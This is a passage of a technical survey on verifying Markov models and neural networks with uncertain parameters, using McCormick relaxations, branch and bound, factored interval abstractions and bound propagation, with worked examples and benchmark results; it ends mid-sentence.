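One example is a cloud service that admits a request with probability p in [0.2, 0.9] and repairs a fault with probability q in [0.2, 0.8]. With ε = η = 0.05, fitting a linear polynomial requires 280 samples. For a policy that always attempts a repair, the polynomial fitted to the probability of recovery is −0.375 + 0.821p + 0.599q, with λ = 0.090. Its maximum is 0.843, at p = 0.9 and q = 0.8. Adding λ gives 0.933, so with 95% confidence the true probability is below 0.94 for at least 95% of the settings of p and q.

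The polynomial can also guide the search for a violation. If the limit were 0.60, solving the exact model at the same corner would give 0.859, which is a violation. That result is certain because it comes from a real parameter setting, whereas the conclusion that the probability stays below 0.94 is only statistical.

A simpler check takes the largest sampled value. In the same example, now with the best policy for each setting, the largest of 200 was 0.856. A limit of 0.857 would pass this check, although the probability reaches 0.859 at the corner.

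This weakness matters for a learned model because the true parameters are fixed and could lie in the exceptional 5%. Like the scenario approach, this method is better suited to parameters that vary from one use to the next.

Chi and colleagues also search for the best or worst parameter values with DIRECT, short for "dividing rectangles". DIRECT repeatedly divides the parameter space into boxes and evaluates the result at their centres, balancing promising boxes against large unexplored ones. Parameter lifting instead bounds the result over a whole box. Turning the best value DIRECT finds into an absolute bound requires a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the result changes with the parameters.

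For the valve, the slope of θ(1 − θ) is at most 0.6 in absolute value on [0.2, 0.6]. If this range is divided into three equal pieces, the values at the centres are 0.196, 0.240 and 0.249. Every θ is within 0.067 of a centre, so the true maximum is at most 0.249 + 0.6 × 0.067, or about 0.289. This calculation needs a valid Lipschitz constant, here 0.6, which can be difficult to find for a large model. If DIRECT searches the fitted polynomial rather than the exact model, the fitting error widens the gap and the guarantee becomes statistical again.

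DIRECT solved fewer of the 2,997 benchmarks than the authors' earlier sampling-based optimiser. Where both succeeded, DIRECT was usually faster and often found slightly better values.

### Tightening the range of each variable

McCormick inequalities tighten as the ranges of their variables shrink, and the other constraints in a problem often imply narrower ranges than the initial ones. Optimisation-based bound tightening finds these ranges by solving two linear programs per variable, to minimise and maximise it over the current relaxation. It then rebuilds the McCormick inequalities with the new ranges and repeats. Schnitzer and colleagues use this procedure to prepare the region of parameter values before computing a policy.

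For the valve, data showing that θ(1 − θ) is between 0.22 and 0.26 raised the lower limit on θ from 0.2 to 0.30 in one round. Over the range [0.30, 0.60], with z again standing for θ², one of the rebuilt inequalities is z ≥ 0.6θ − 0.09, which gives

θ − z ≤ 0.4θ + 0.09

The left side must be at least 0.22, so θ must be at least 0.325. A third round gives 0.3268, which matches the exact limit to four decimal places.

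The same procedure can prove a requirement directly. To check that θ(1 − θ) always stays below 0.26, we assume the opposite by adding the constraint θ − z ≥ 0.26. We start again from [0.2, 0.6], and the first round narrows θ to [0.367, 0.5]. Over this range, the McCormick inequalities imply θ − z ≤ 0.25, which contradicts the added constraint. This proves, without splitting, that θ(1 − θ) stays below 0.26 for every permitted θ.

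Each round requires solving two linear programs for every variable, including the auxiliary variables that stand for products. Tightening also cannot force different states to use the same parameter value. If the bound is loose because each pulse has its own θ, the remedy is to split the range or merge the pulses.

### Branch and bound

A branch-and-bound solver combines splitting with a search for real solutions. It bounds the objective over each box, keeps the best real value found so far, and discards every box whose bound is no better. To find the valve's maximum, it can use the McCormick inequalities for the merged step:

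| Range of θ | Upper bound | Value at the midpoint | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.2, 0.6] | 0.28 | 0.24 | Split at 0.4 |
| [0.2, 0.4] | 0.24 | 0.21 | Discard |
| [0.4, 0.6] | 0.26 | 0.25 | Split at 0.5 |
| [0.4, 0.5] | 0.25 | 0.2475 | Discard |
| [0.5, 0.6] | 0.25 | 0.2475 | Discard |

No box remains that could contain a value above 0.25, so 0.25 is the exact maximum. Two splits now prove the requirement of at most 0.25, which splitting with separate copies could never prove. The search finds the exact maximum because one split happens to fall on the best θ. Usually the bound only approaches the best value, and the solver stops when the difference is below a chosen tolerance.

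### Probabilities supplied by a trained predictor

In *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters*, Maaz and Chan (2025) apply branch and bound to Markov models whose probabilities and rewards are outputs of a trained predictor. For instance, a hospital might predict a patient's chances of recovery from age and symptoms. The predictor is fixed and its input x is uncertain, so the question is how good or bad the outcome can be for any patient in a given group X.

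Let μ be the distribution over starting states, P the matrix of transition probabilities, r the vector of rewards and v the vector of values. The problem is to maximise or minimise Σ μᵢvᵢ under these constraints:

| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v = γPv + r | v contains the expected discounted rewards |
| y = f(x), with x in X | y is the predictor's output for a patient in the group |
| μ, P and r are linear in y, plus constants | The output determines the model |
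| μ and every row of P sum to 1, with entries in [0, 1] | The probabilities are valid |

This program is bilinear because both Σ μᵢvᵢ and Pv multiply unknown probabilities by unknown values. The same x determines every transition, so the program keeps the dependencies between states that a rectangular relaxation would drop.

Linear constraints and yes-or-no variables can represent linear models, decision trees and neural networks with ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input. Classifiers such as logistic regression also need a curved function to turn scores into probabilities. The solver approximates this curve with straight pieces, which it refines as it runs.

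### Passing bounds from the predictor to the values

Gurobi, a commercial solver, can find the global optimum of a bilinear program, but it is slow when the variables have wide ranges. Maaz and Chan therefore compute narrower ranges first. They minimise and maximise each predictor output over X, then use the linear equations to turn these limits into intervals for μ, P and r.

The next step bounds the values. If rewards are between r_min and r_max at every step, the discounted total must be between r_min/(1 − γ) and r_max/(1 − γ). This bound ignores the transition probabilities, so they tighten it with the interval Gauss–Seidel method. The method solves the value equation for one state at a time:

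vᵢ = [ rᵢ + γ Σ Pᵢⱼvⱼ ] / (1 − γPᵢᵢ)

The sum runs over all states j other than i. The method evaluates the right-hand side with intervals to get a new range for vᵢ, then intersects it with the old range before moving to the next state.

For example, suppose a machine earns 10 per step while it runs and nothing after it breaks. It survives each step with probability between 0.7 and 0.8, and γ = 0.9. The initial range for the value of both states is [0, 100]. The first pass narrows the running state's range to [27.0, 100] and the broken state's to exactly 0. In the second pass, the running state's value is 10/(1 − 0.9p), with p between 0.7 and 0.8, so its range shrinks to [27.0, 35.7], which is exact.

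The method does not always work this well. Maaz and Chan show that it gives the tightest ranges the intervals allow if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of upper bounds on P is at most 1/γ. Since every row of P sums to 1, this eigenvalue is at least 1. With γ = 0.97, it must therefore lie between 1 and about 1.03, which usually requires narrow intervals. (In the paper's example of a matrix that meets the condition, the upper bounds in one row sum to only 0.9, so no valid transition matrix fits them.)

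### Where the speed-up comes from

Maaz and Chan report speed-ups of up to 100 times in their summary, and larger ones in their experiments with decision trees. The model in these experiments had 20 states, and three trees supplied its rewards, its starting distribution and one row of its transition matrix. They trained the trees on random data with five features. The average time fell from 82.1 to 0.7 seconds for trees of depth 6, a factor of 117, and from 665.3 to 1.7 seconds for trees of depth 8, a factor of 391.

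They then repeated the depth-8 experiment, adding one step at a time:

| Bounds given to the solver | Average time (seconds) | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 710.79 | 6 of 10 |
| Predictor outputs | 292.36 | 8 of 10 |
| Also μ, P and r | 282.42 | 7 of 10 |
| Also initial bounds on v | 1.85 | 10 of 10 |
| Also Gauss–Seidel | 1.89 | 10 of 10 |

Almost all the improvement comes from the simple bound on v, and Gauss–Seidel makes no measurable difference. Maaz and Chan turned off Gurobi's presolve, which automatically simplifies the problem and can itself tighten bounds, so the speed-up over the solver's normal settings may be smaller.

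Other experiments varied the number of states from 5 to 200 and the number of predictors from 3 to 21, and the new method was consistently faster. With neural networks, the direct approach exceeded the 20-minute limit every time, even for a single hidden layer of five units. The new method solved every problem with one hidden layer and most with two, but often ran out of time with two layers of 20 units.

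All of these experiments use discounted rewards. The method extends to the expected number of steps before an event, but the initial bound on v can then be as high as a million steps with the software's default settings. Since that bound accounts for most of the speed-up, the method may not achieve the same speed-up in this case.

### A healthcare case

Maaz and Chan also apply their software to a 20-state model of patients who have had a cardiac arrest outside hospital. The states record the patient's level of disability, the time since discharge, and death. A decision tree, trained on data from 22,017 cardiac arrests in Canada, predicts the patient's condition at discharge from age, sex, the circumstances of the arrest and the time until defibrillation. The outcome is net monetary benefit, which converts health gains into money and subtracts costs.

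The highest possible benefit was about 50% greater for men than for women. Maaz and Chan attribute the difference to lower mortality among men and cite medical studies that report the same pattern. However, this compares the best cases the tree allows, not average patients, and the best case may be a combination of features that few patients have.

This case also does not test the difficult part of the method. The transition probabilities and rewards come from the medical literature and are fixed, so v is known in advance and the objective is linear in μ. The bounds hold only for the tree's predictions, so if the tree underestimates the risk of death for some patients, their true outcome can be worse than the computed minimum.

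## Verifying continuous systems through factored finite models

The Markov models so far have finitely many states, but a drone's position or a room's temperature varies continuously. One can verify such a system by replacing it with a finite abstraction, an interval MDP whose intervals cover everything the original system can do. If the system has several coordinates with independent noise, the abstraction produces the same product sets as independent components do.

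### From regions to intervals

At each step, the system moves from state x to f(x, u, v), where u is an input chosen by the agent and v is random noise. The finite model divides the state space into regions, usually the cells of a grid, and treats each region as a single state. An extra state represents leaving the grid. For each input and each pair of regions, the model records the lowest and highest probability of moving from any point in the first region into the second. A region counts as a target only if all of it lies in the target set, but counts as unsafe if any part of it is unsafe.

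The true transition probabilities at every point of a region lie within that region's intervals, so the robust value is a lower bound for the continuous system when the agent applies the action computed for its current region. The alternative is an ordinary MDP with one probability per transition and a separate error term. *IMPaCT* (2024), which presents a tool for building interval MDPs, points out that this error term grows without limit as the time horizon grows.

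Suppose a system has two coordinates, x and y, each between 0 and 2. The next value of each is half its current value plus independent noise, uniform between 0 and 1. A 2 × 2 grid splits each coordinate at 1 into a low and a high cell. The next x is high with probability x/2, which is between 0 and 0.5 if x starts low, and the same holds for y. Multiplying the bounds gives these intervals for a start in the low-low region:

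| Next region | Interval | A spurious distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | [0.25, 1] | 0.50 |
| Only x high | [0, 0.50] | 0.25 |
| Only y high | [0, 0.50] | 0.25 |
| Both high | [0, 0.25] | 0 |

In the last column, x and y are each high with probability 0.25. Since the noise is independent, the probability that both are high should be 0.0625, not 0.

Multiplying the bounds also wastes memory. For each starting region and input, the multiplied model stores one interval per destination region, while the separate bounds need one per cell of each coordinate. Both need four intervals on the 2 × 2 grid. On a 10 × 10 grid, the multiplied model needs 100 and the separate bounds need 20. With four coordinates of ten cells each, the counts grow to 10,000 and 40.

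### Solving one coordinate at a time

Mathiesen and colleagues therefore keep the coordinates' intervals separate, in a model they call an orthogonally decoupled interval MDP. Its uncertainty set at each state and action is the product set, so the inner problem is again non-linear, and they solve it one coordinate at a time. With two coordinates, the algorithm finds the worst distribution for the second coordinate by sorting, once for each outcome of the first. It then sorts the resulting expected values to find the worst distribution for the first coordinate. With 50 cells per coordinate, this takes 51 sorts of 50 values instead of one sort of 2,500.

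This step is a relaxation because the algorithm can choose a different distribution of the second coordinate for each outcome of the first, while the product set requires the same distribution for every outcome.

The two-component machine has the same structure, with p in [0.2, 0.6] and q in [0.1, 0.3]. To maximise the probability of exactly one failure, the algorithm sets q = 0.1 if the first component fails and q = 0.3 if it works. The probabilities of exactly one failure are then 0.9 and 0.3. Setting p = 0.6 gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. The exact maximum is 0.58, and multiplying the intervals gives an upper bound of 0.70. Solving for the components in the other order also gives 0.66, so neither order proves that the probability is at most 0.6, as required.

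Mathiesen and colleagues prove that their bound is never looser than the one from multiplied intervals. For two coordinates, the McCormick program with the sum and marginal equations is at least as tight again. If pᵢ is at least aᵢ and qⱼ is between cⱼ and dⱼ, two of its inequalities are

hᵢⱼ ≥ cⱼpᵢ + aᵢ(qⱼ − cⱼ) ≥ cⱼpᵢ

hᵢⱼ ≤ dⱼpᵢ − aᵢ(dⱼ − qⱼ) ≤ dⱼpᵢ

The outer bounds, cⱼpᵢ and dⱼpᵢ, are the limits that the coordinate-wise algorithm places on each joint probability. But the McCormick program has more than 10,000 constraints for two coordinates with 50 cells each, while the coordinate-wise algorithm requires only sorting.

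The coordinate-wise answer is exact if the algorithm picks the same distribution for the second coordinate after every outcome of the first, because its choices then form a real product distribution. This happens, for example, when a higher second coordinate is always better.

### Savings in memory and time

In 2025, Mathiesen and colleagues compared their method with two that use ordinary interval MDPs on the same grids. One multiplies the coordinates' bounds together, and the other, IMPaCT, uses non-linear optimisation to bound each joint probability directly. The table gives the guaranteed probability of success within ten steps, averaged over starting regions, with memory use in brackets.

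| Benchmark | Separate coordinates | Multiplied bounds | IMPaCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car parking, 2 coordinates | 0.269 (19 MB) | 0.213 (138 MB) | 0.213 (305 MB) |
| Robot reachability, 2 coordinates | 0.889 (22 MB) | 0.881 (88 MB) | 0.890 (307 MB) |
| Building automation, 4 coordinates | 0.263 (3 MB) | 0.090 (105 MB) | 0.174 (96 MB) |
| Linear system, 7 coordinates | 0.952 (2.3 GB) | Timed out | Out of memory |

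The seven-coordinate system has about two million regions, and IMPaCT would have needed around 70 terabytes. The factored model took 66 seconds to build and almost four hours to solve.

IMPaCT was slightly better on the robot. With separate intervals, the worst starting point in the region can differ for each coordinate, while a direct bound on the joint probability uses the same point for all of them. Suppose x ranges from 0 to 1 across a region, and the system independently moves right with probability x and up with probability 1 − x. The probability that it does both is x(1 − x), which is at most 0.25, but separate intervals of [0, 1] allow a probability of 1.

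A small model can still be slow to solve or uninformative. On a cart-pole system whose dynamics came from a neural network, the factored model took four minutes to build and nine minutes to solve. The multiplied model took almost 12 hours to build but four seconds to solve. Both models gave average guarantees below 0.01, which is too low to be useful.

The memory advantage also depends on which method the factored model is compared with. In car parking over 100 steps, SySCoRe, a tool that uses ordinary MDPs with a separate error term, needed 360,000 regions and 115 MB of memory for an average gap of 0.006 between the upper and lower bounds. The factored model reached 0.007 with 22,500 regions but used 938 MB. Mathiesen and colleagues expect the smaller number of regions to matter more in higher dimensions.

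### Recording where each part of the noise leads

In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) reduce spurious distributions in another way that does not require independent coordinates. They divide the possible noise values into cells with known probabilities. For each cell, they compute a reachable set containing every state the system can enter from the starting region when the noise falls in that cell.

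In their example, there are six regions in a row and five noise cells, each with probability 0.2. The first cell leads to region 1 or 2, the second to region 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, which leads to region 5 or 6. Four models keep different amounts of this information:

- An interval MDP bounds the probability of each region by counting the noise cells that must lead there and those that might.
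- A two-layer interval MDP, introduced in earlier work, also bounds the probability of larger blocks that do not overlap, here regions 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6.
- A multi-interval MDP can bound the probability of any clusters of regions, including overlapping ones. Here the clusters are all five pairs of neighbouring regions.
- A set-valued MDP records that each noise cell leads to its own cluster with probability exactly 0.2 and leaves open how this probability divides within the cluster.

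Suppose the six regions have values 0.2, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0.5. The models then give these worst cases:

| Model | Worst distribution over regions 1 to 6 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.04 |
| Two-layer | 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0, 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Multi-interval | 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0, 0.2, 0 | 0.24 |
| Set-valued | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.2 | 0.30 |

The first distribution is spurious because the fifth noise cell must lead to region 5 or 6. The second gives regions 4 and 5 no probability, although the fourth noise cell always leads to one of them. The third gives regions 1 to 3 a total of 0.8, but only three noise cells, with total probability 0.6, can lead there.

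Gracia and Lahijanian prove that the set-valued model's uncertainty set lies inside the multi-interval model's, whatever clusters the multi-interval model uses. A multi-interval model could match the set-valued model by bounding every possible union of regions, but the number of unions grows exponentially.

The set-valued model is also easy to solve. For each noise cell, the algorithm finds the lowest value in that cell's cluster, then averages these minimums, weighted by the cells' probabilities. In the example, the minimums are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0.5, which average to 0.30. Multi-interval models, by contrast, require solving a linear program for each state and action in every round.

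The experiments measured the average gap between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success:

| Benchmark | Interval | Two-layer | Multi-interval | Set-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D unicycle, 901 regions | 0.156 | 0.129 | 0.099 | 0.083 |
| 3D unicycle, 37 noise cells | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.740 | 0.558 |
| 3D unicycle, 101 noise cells | 0.497 | 0.490 | Timed out | 0.260 |
| Temperature of four rooms | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.102 | 0.021 |

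For the four rooms, the set-valued model took 6.8 minutes to solve and 0.54 GB to store, compared with 1.1 minutes and 0.20 GB for the interval model. The multi-interval model took 110 minutes. Gracia and Lahijanian did not test orthogonally decoupled models in these experiments, so the results do not show which of the two approaches is tighter.

### Learning the factored model from data

The set-valued construction needs the system's dynamics and the noise probabilities. If both are unknown, one can learn the intervals from observed transitions. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that learns interval and two-layer models from a simulator. The bounds on blocks again tighten the guarantees, but the tool does not separate the coordinates.

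In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026) learn separate intervals for each coordinate. They assume that the noise in different coordinates is independent, so the coordinates of the next state are independent given the current state and input. They also assume a known Lipschitz constant for each coordinate, which limits how far its next value can shift when the current state or input changes and the noise stays the same. Each observation includes a state, an input and the next state, but not the noise.

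For a given region and action, the algorithm collects the transitions that start in the region. Each transition shows where the system went from only one point, but the intervals must cover the whole region. The algorithm therefore draws a box around each observed next state, large enough to contain the next state from any other point in the region under the same noise.

Take a single coordinate and the region [0, 1], with Lipschitz constant 0.5. If a transition starts at 0.4, the farthest point of the region is 0.6 away, so the next value could differ by at most 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the observed next value is 2.4, the box is [2.1, 2.7], which lies inside the cell [2, 3). If it is 1.8, the box is [1.5, 2.1], which touches that cell but also the one below. (If the recorded input differs from the one the policy will use, the box grows further.)

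For each cell of each coordinate, the algorithm counts the boxes inside the cell and the boxes that touch it. The Clopper–Pearson method turns the first count into a lower confidence limit on the probability of entering the cell, and the second into an upper limit. Suppose 600 of 1,000 boxes lie inside a cell and 750 touch it. If each limit may fail with probability 0.000001, the interval is about [0.52, 0.81].

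With probability at least 1 − β, where β is again the total error probability, the intervals are valid for every action at every point of every region. The PAC guarantee then also holds for the continuous system.

Part of the gain from learning the coordinates separately comes from dividing β among fewer intervals. For a robot with four coordinates of 30 cells each, this reduces the number of samples needed for a Hoeffding interval of a given width by about 27%. Another part comes from counting boxes in one coordinate at a time. In a flat model, a box raises a joint region's lower bound only if it lies inside that region along every coordinate.

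Nazeri and colleagues compared their method, at 95% confidence, with the flat method from *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025). The table shows the guaranteed probability of success for different numbers of samples per region and action.

| Benchmark | Model | 1,000 samples | 5,000 samples | 25,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 coordinates | Flat | 35.0% | 77.7% | 89.3% |
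| | Factored | 49.4% | 81.3% | 90.8% |
| Unicycle, 3 coordinates | Flat | 0.1% | 56.3% | 86.1% |
| | Factored | 26.8% | 76.0% | 92.2% |
| Planar robot, 4 coordinates | Flat | Out of memory | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| | Factored | 50.2% | 78.8% | 86.8% |

The factored unicycle model used 401 MB instead of 6.2 GB, and the factored planar robot model used 3.4 GB instead of 80 GB. However, the unicycle has 125,000 regions and nine actions. Even 1,000 samples for each region-action pair amount to more than a billion transitions, which a simulator can supply but a physical vehicle could not.

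### Where the learned guarantee breaks down

The independence assumption is necessary. Nazeri and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of the grid's regions do not factor into one distribution per coordinate, no product set can contain them, however wide its intervals are. When the model is known, a weighted mixture of normal distributions, each with independent coordinates, can still approximate correlated noise. Mathiesen and colleagues build a factored model for each distribution in the mixture and then find the worst permitted weights.

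Requirements over an unlimited horizon cause a different problem because finite data cannot rule out a transition. Every region has a positive upper bound on the probability of entering it, even if no sample came near it. If the worst case can enter an unsafe region with probability 0.001 at every step, the probability of staying safe is at most 0.37 after 1,000 steps and approaches 0 as the steps continue. Nazeri and colleagues show that the guaranteed probability of staying safe forever is therefore 0 for every policy and any amount of data. Limits on the size of the noise would remove the impossible transitions.

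Lower bounds of zero can also cause problems, as with the coin tossed until it lands heads. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls a model stable if every transition has either a positive lower bound or an upper bound of zero. Questions that depend only on which transitions are possible have the same answers in stable models as in ordinary MDPs. Learned abstractions are usually not stable, because unobserved transitions have a lower bound of zero and a positive upper bound.

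### Finding the source of a loose bound

A learned factored model can give a weak guarantee because the product relaxation is loose, there are too few samples or the grid is too coarse. Each cause has a different remedy, so it helps to test for all three before collecting more samples or refining the grid.

The product relaxation is the easiest to isolate because one can keep the intervals fixed and change only the solution method. Schnitzer and colleagues proved that checking products of vertices gives the exact worst case for those intervals. If there are too many vertices, one can solve the McCormick program to see how much of the loss is recoverable. Before trying either, one can check whether the coordinate-wise algorithm chose the same distribution for each later coordinate regardless of the earlier outcomes. If it did so at every state and action, the product relaxation did not cause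 the loss.

To estimate the effect of limited data, one can replace the confidence limits with the observed fractions and solve the model again. In the example with 1,000 boxes, this narrows the interval from [0.52, 0.81] to [0.60, 0.75]. The narrower interval estimates what unlimited data would give on the same grid, but it is not a valid guarantee. Collecting more data tests the effect directly. The factored unicycle's guarantee rose from 26.8% with 1,000 samples to 92.2% with more samples on the same grid, so lack of data accounted for at least 65 percentage points of the original shortfall.

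The remaining width of 0.15 in the example comes from the grid. Points in the same region really do differ, and the boxes are too large because the Lipschitz constant describes the most sensitive case. Comparing the guarantee with the policy's success rate in simulation shows how much conservativeness remains. In the 3D unicycle experiment with 101 noise cells, where the model was known, the set-valued guarantee averaged 0.71 over a sample of starting regions, while the policy succeeded in 91% of simulations.

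Refining the grid usually helps when the model is known. In the car parking benchmark, the average gap fell from 0.020 with 2,500 regions to 0.003 with 90,000. But with a fixed set of samples, refinement can make the guarantee worse. Halving the width of every region in three dimensions leaves each one with about an eighth of the data, so the statistical part of each interval becomes nearly three times as wide.

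## Bounding neural networks whose weights are uncertain

The neural networks described so far were trained predictors with fixed weights and uncertain inputs, but the weights can be uncertain too. Bayesian training produces a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single value for each. Engineers often round weights to a few bits to save memory. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.7, rounding to 4 bits uses steps of 0.1 and moves each weight by up to 0.05. Faulty memory can flip a stored bit, and further training changes many weights slightly. A property proved for a whole range of weights still holds after any rounding, fault or update that keeps the weights within that range.

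### Products of weights and activations

A feedforward network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a bias, and applies an activation function φ:

z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and the output is φ(z)

The outputs, called activations, are the inputs of the next layer. The most common activation function is ReLU, or max(0, z).

If the weights are fixed, z is linear in the inputs, so only the activation function needs a relaxation. If they are uncertain, every term wx is a product of two unknowns, like pq in the two-component machine, and the output of a three-layer network contains products of three weights.

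### Interval propagation

The simplest method bounds one layer at a time. If w is in [a, b] and x is in [c, d], the lowest and highest values of wx are among ac, ad, bc and bd, for the same reason that checking the vertices was enough for independent components. Adding the lowest products to the lowest bias gives a lower bound on z, and adding the highest products to the highest bias gives an upper bound. If φ never decreases, applying it to both bounds on z gives bounds on the activation, which become an input range for the next layer.

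Suppose a unit has two inputs, x₁ in [1, 2] and x₂ in [0, 1], with weights w₁ in [0.4, 0.6] and w₂ in [−1, −0.8] and a bias of 0.1. The products are in [0.4, 1.2] and [−1, 0], so the pre-activation z is in [−0.5, 1.3] and the ReLU output is in [0, 1.3]. These ranges are exact because each unknown appears only once.

Interval bounds stop being exact when an unknown appears more than once. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same weight at many positions in an image. Suppose a weight w in [−1, 1] multiplies one pixel of brightness x in [1, 2] and a neighbouring pixel of brightness 1, and a later step computes the difference, wx − w. Interval propagation puts wx in [−2, 2] and w in [−1, 1], which gives [−3, 3] for the difference. But wx − w equals w(x − 1), and x − 1 is between 0 and 1, so the true range is [−1, 1].

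Networks without shared weights have the same problem, because one activation usually feeds several units of the next layer, and interval propagation lets that activation take a different value in each.

### Linear bounds

The McCormick inequalities recover the exact range in this example. Writing h for wx, two of them are h ≥ w − x + 1 and h ≤ w + x − 1. Subtracting w gives

1 − x ≤ h − w ≤ x − 1

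Since x is at most 2, h − w is in [−1, 1].

Linear bound propagation extends this idea to a whole network. Instead of two numbers, it keeps two linear functions for each unit, one below the unit's value and one above it, which depend on the network's inputs and the weights. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, bound each product with two of the four McCormick inequalities:

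wx ≥ ax + cw − ac

wx ≤ bx + cw − bc

The error of the lower bound is (w − a)(x − c), and the error of the upper bound is (b − w)(x − c). Neither error can exceed the width of the weight's range times the width of the activation's range. There is no error if either value is known, and halving both ranges cuts the largest possible error to a quarter.

Keeping only two of the inequalities can give looser bounds than interval propagation. If w and x are both in [−1, 1], the lower bound becomes −x − w − 1, which can be as low as −3, although the product is never below −1. For a single product, this cannot happen when x is the output of a ReLU, because x is then never negative. A program can compute both kinds of bounds and keep the tighter one, since both are sound.

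The activation function needs its own relaxation. Suppose z is in [l, u]. If l is at least 0, ReLU leaves z unchanged, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. Otherwise, the tightest linear upper bound is the line through the function's values at the two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Both 0 and z are valid lower bounds. DeepPoly picks whichever leaves the smaller area between it and the upper line, which is z if u is greater than −l and 0 if u is less than −l. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds on DeepPoly.

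A loose range for z also loosens this step. With the exact range [−1, 1] for z = wx − w, the upper line is (z + 1)/2, which exceeds ReLU by 0.5 at z = 0. With the interval range [−3, 3], the line is (z + 3)/2, which exceeds ReLU by 1.5 at the same point.

Linear bounds take more computation than interval bounds. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) gives a computational complexity proportional to Knm for interval bounds and K²nm for linear bounds, where K is the number of hidden layers and the largest weight matrix has n × m entries.

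### Mixed monotonicity

Another approach uses the direction in which each unknown moves the output. If the output always rises with every weight and input, its minimum is at their lowest values and its maximum at their highest. Mixed monotonicity extends this to functions that rise in some places and fall in others. It bounds the derivative with respect to each unknown, treats the function as rising or falling according to the midpoint of that range, and adds a correction for the part of the range with the opposite sign:

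lower bound = value at the low corner − Σ eⱼ

upper bound = value at the high corner + Σ eⱼ

Here eⱼ is the largest derivative of the wrong sign, in absolute value, times the width of the unknown's range.

For wx − w, the derivative with respect to w is x − 1, which is never negative. The derivative with respect to x is w, which is between −1 and 1, so the correction is 1 × 1 = 1. If we treat the function as rising in x, the low corner is w = −1, x = 1, with value 0, and the high corner is w = 1, x = 2, with value 1. Subtracting the correction from the low value and adding it to the high value gives the range [−1, 2]. Treating the function as falling in x gives [−2, 1]. Both ranges are valid, and their overlap, [−1, 1], is the exact range.

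*Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (Meyer, 2023) applies the method with one direction per unknown. To tighten the result, the algorithm bounds each layer's output several times, starting once from each earlier layer, and intersects the ranges. It works with any activation function whose derivative it can bound, including non-monotonic ones.

Meyer compared mixed monotonicity with error-based symbolic interval propagation (ESIP), which keeps a symbolic expression for each unit and records the relaxation errors separately. When only the inputs are uncertain, each expression is linear and short, and ESIP often gives better results than mixed monotonicity. When the weights are uncertain too, the expressions contain products of weights from different layers, and storing them for a network with three layers of 20 units could take 215 GB.

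The test used random ReLU networks with 20 inputs and 20 units in every layer. Each input, weight and bias had a random range within [−1, 1]. Meyer averaged the results over ten runs on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The width in the table is the square root of the sum of the squared widths of the 20 output ranges.

| Layers | Mixed monotonicity: width | Time | ESIP: width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
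| 1 | 21.2 | 0.067 s | 21.2 | 0.79 s |
| 2 | 201 | 0.25 s | 263 | 368 s |
| 3 | 2,144 | 0.64 s | Out of memory | – |
| 4 | 21,796 | 1.4 s | – | – |
| 6 | 2.9 million | 4.2 s | – | – |
| 10 | 44 billion | 18 s | – | – |

Mixed monotonicity was therefore tighter and about 1,500 times faster on two layers. It also bounded a network with ten layers of 100 units and the non-monotonic activation function SiLU in 47 minutes, using less than 1 GB of memory. But Meyer did not compare it with plain interval propagation or McCormick bounds, so the test does not show how it ranks against them. Its ranges for deep networks are also far too wide to prove anything useful.

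### How errors grow with depth

The widths in the table grow 10 to 13 times with each added layer. The arithmetic of intervals explains why. Suppose a unit has n inputs, each within ρ of a central value c, and n weights, each within r of a central value w. A single product can differ from wc by up to |w|ρ + r|c| + rρ. Over all n inputs, the deviation of z can reach

n(|w| + r)ρ + nr|c|

The layer thus multiplies the incoming uncertainty by up to n(|w| + r) and adds some of its own. In Meyer's networks, n is 20 and no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the multiplier is at most 20.

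Some of this growth is real, since networks with large, uncertain weights can produce very different outputs. The rest is relaxation error, which can grow even if the true range does not. Take two inputs x and y, each with a range of radius ρ, and let each layer compute (x − y)/√2 and (x + y)/√2. This rotates the pair by 45 degrees. Suppose biases keep both results positive, so ReLU changes nothing. After eight layers, the pair has made a full turn, and the outputs are the original inputs plus constants. But interval propagation widens both ranges by a factor of √2 per layer, so they end up 16 times too wide.

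Linear bounds give the exact result here because they record how both outputs depend on x and y. If the weights are uncertain, each layer adds new McCormick errors proportional to the activation ranges, which are wider in later layers. Narrow weight ranges keep the errors small, but covering a large set of weights then takes many separate boxes.

### Adding up safe boxes of weights

Bayesian training starts from a prior distribution over the weights and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. Computing the posterior exactly is intractable, so most methods approximate it, often with an independent normal distribution for each weight. In two papers, Wicker and colleagues study the probability that a network drawn from this posterior is safe, meaning that it maps every input in a region T to an output in an allowed set S.

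Their algorithm draws a weight vector from the posterior and builds a box around it. It then propagates the box and the input region through the network together. If the resulting output range lies inside S, every network in the box is safe. The algorithm repeats this many times and adds up the posterior probabilities of the safe boxes. If these boxes do not overlap, the sum is a lower bound on the probability of drawing a safe network, because they contain only safe networks but may miss some.

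For independent normal weights with means μⱼ and standard deviations σⱼ, a box that limits each weight to [lⱼ, uⱼ] has probability

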